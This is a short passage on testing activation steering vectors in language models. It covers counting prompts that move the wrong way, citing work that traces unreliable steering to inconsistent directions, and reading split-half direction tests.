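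The test should also count the prompts that move the wrong way, because an average can hide them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes most such failures to activation differences with inconsistent directions, so increasing the steering strength would not fix them. If the directions from both halves pass the test despite a low cosine between them, either the behaviour does not depend on a single direction or the test is too coarse to distinguish them.
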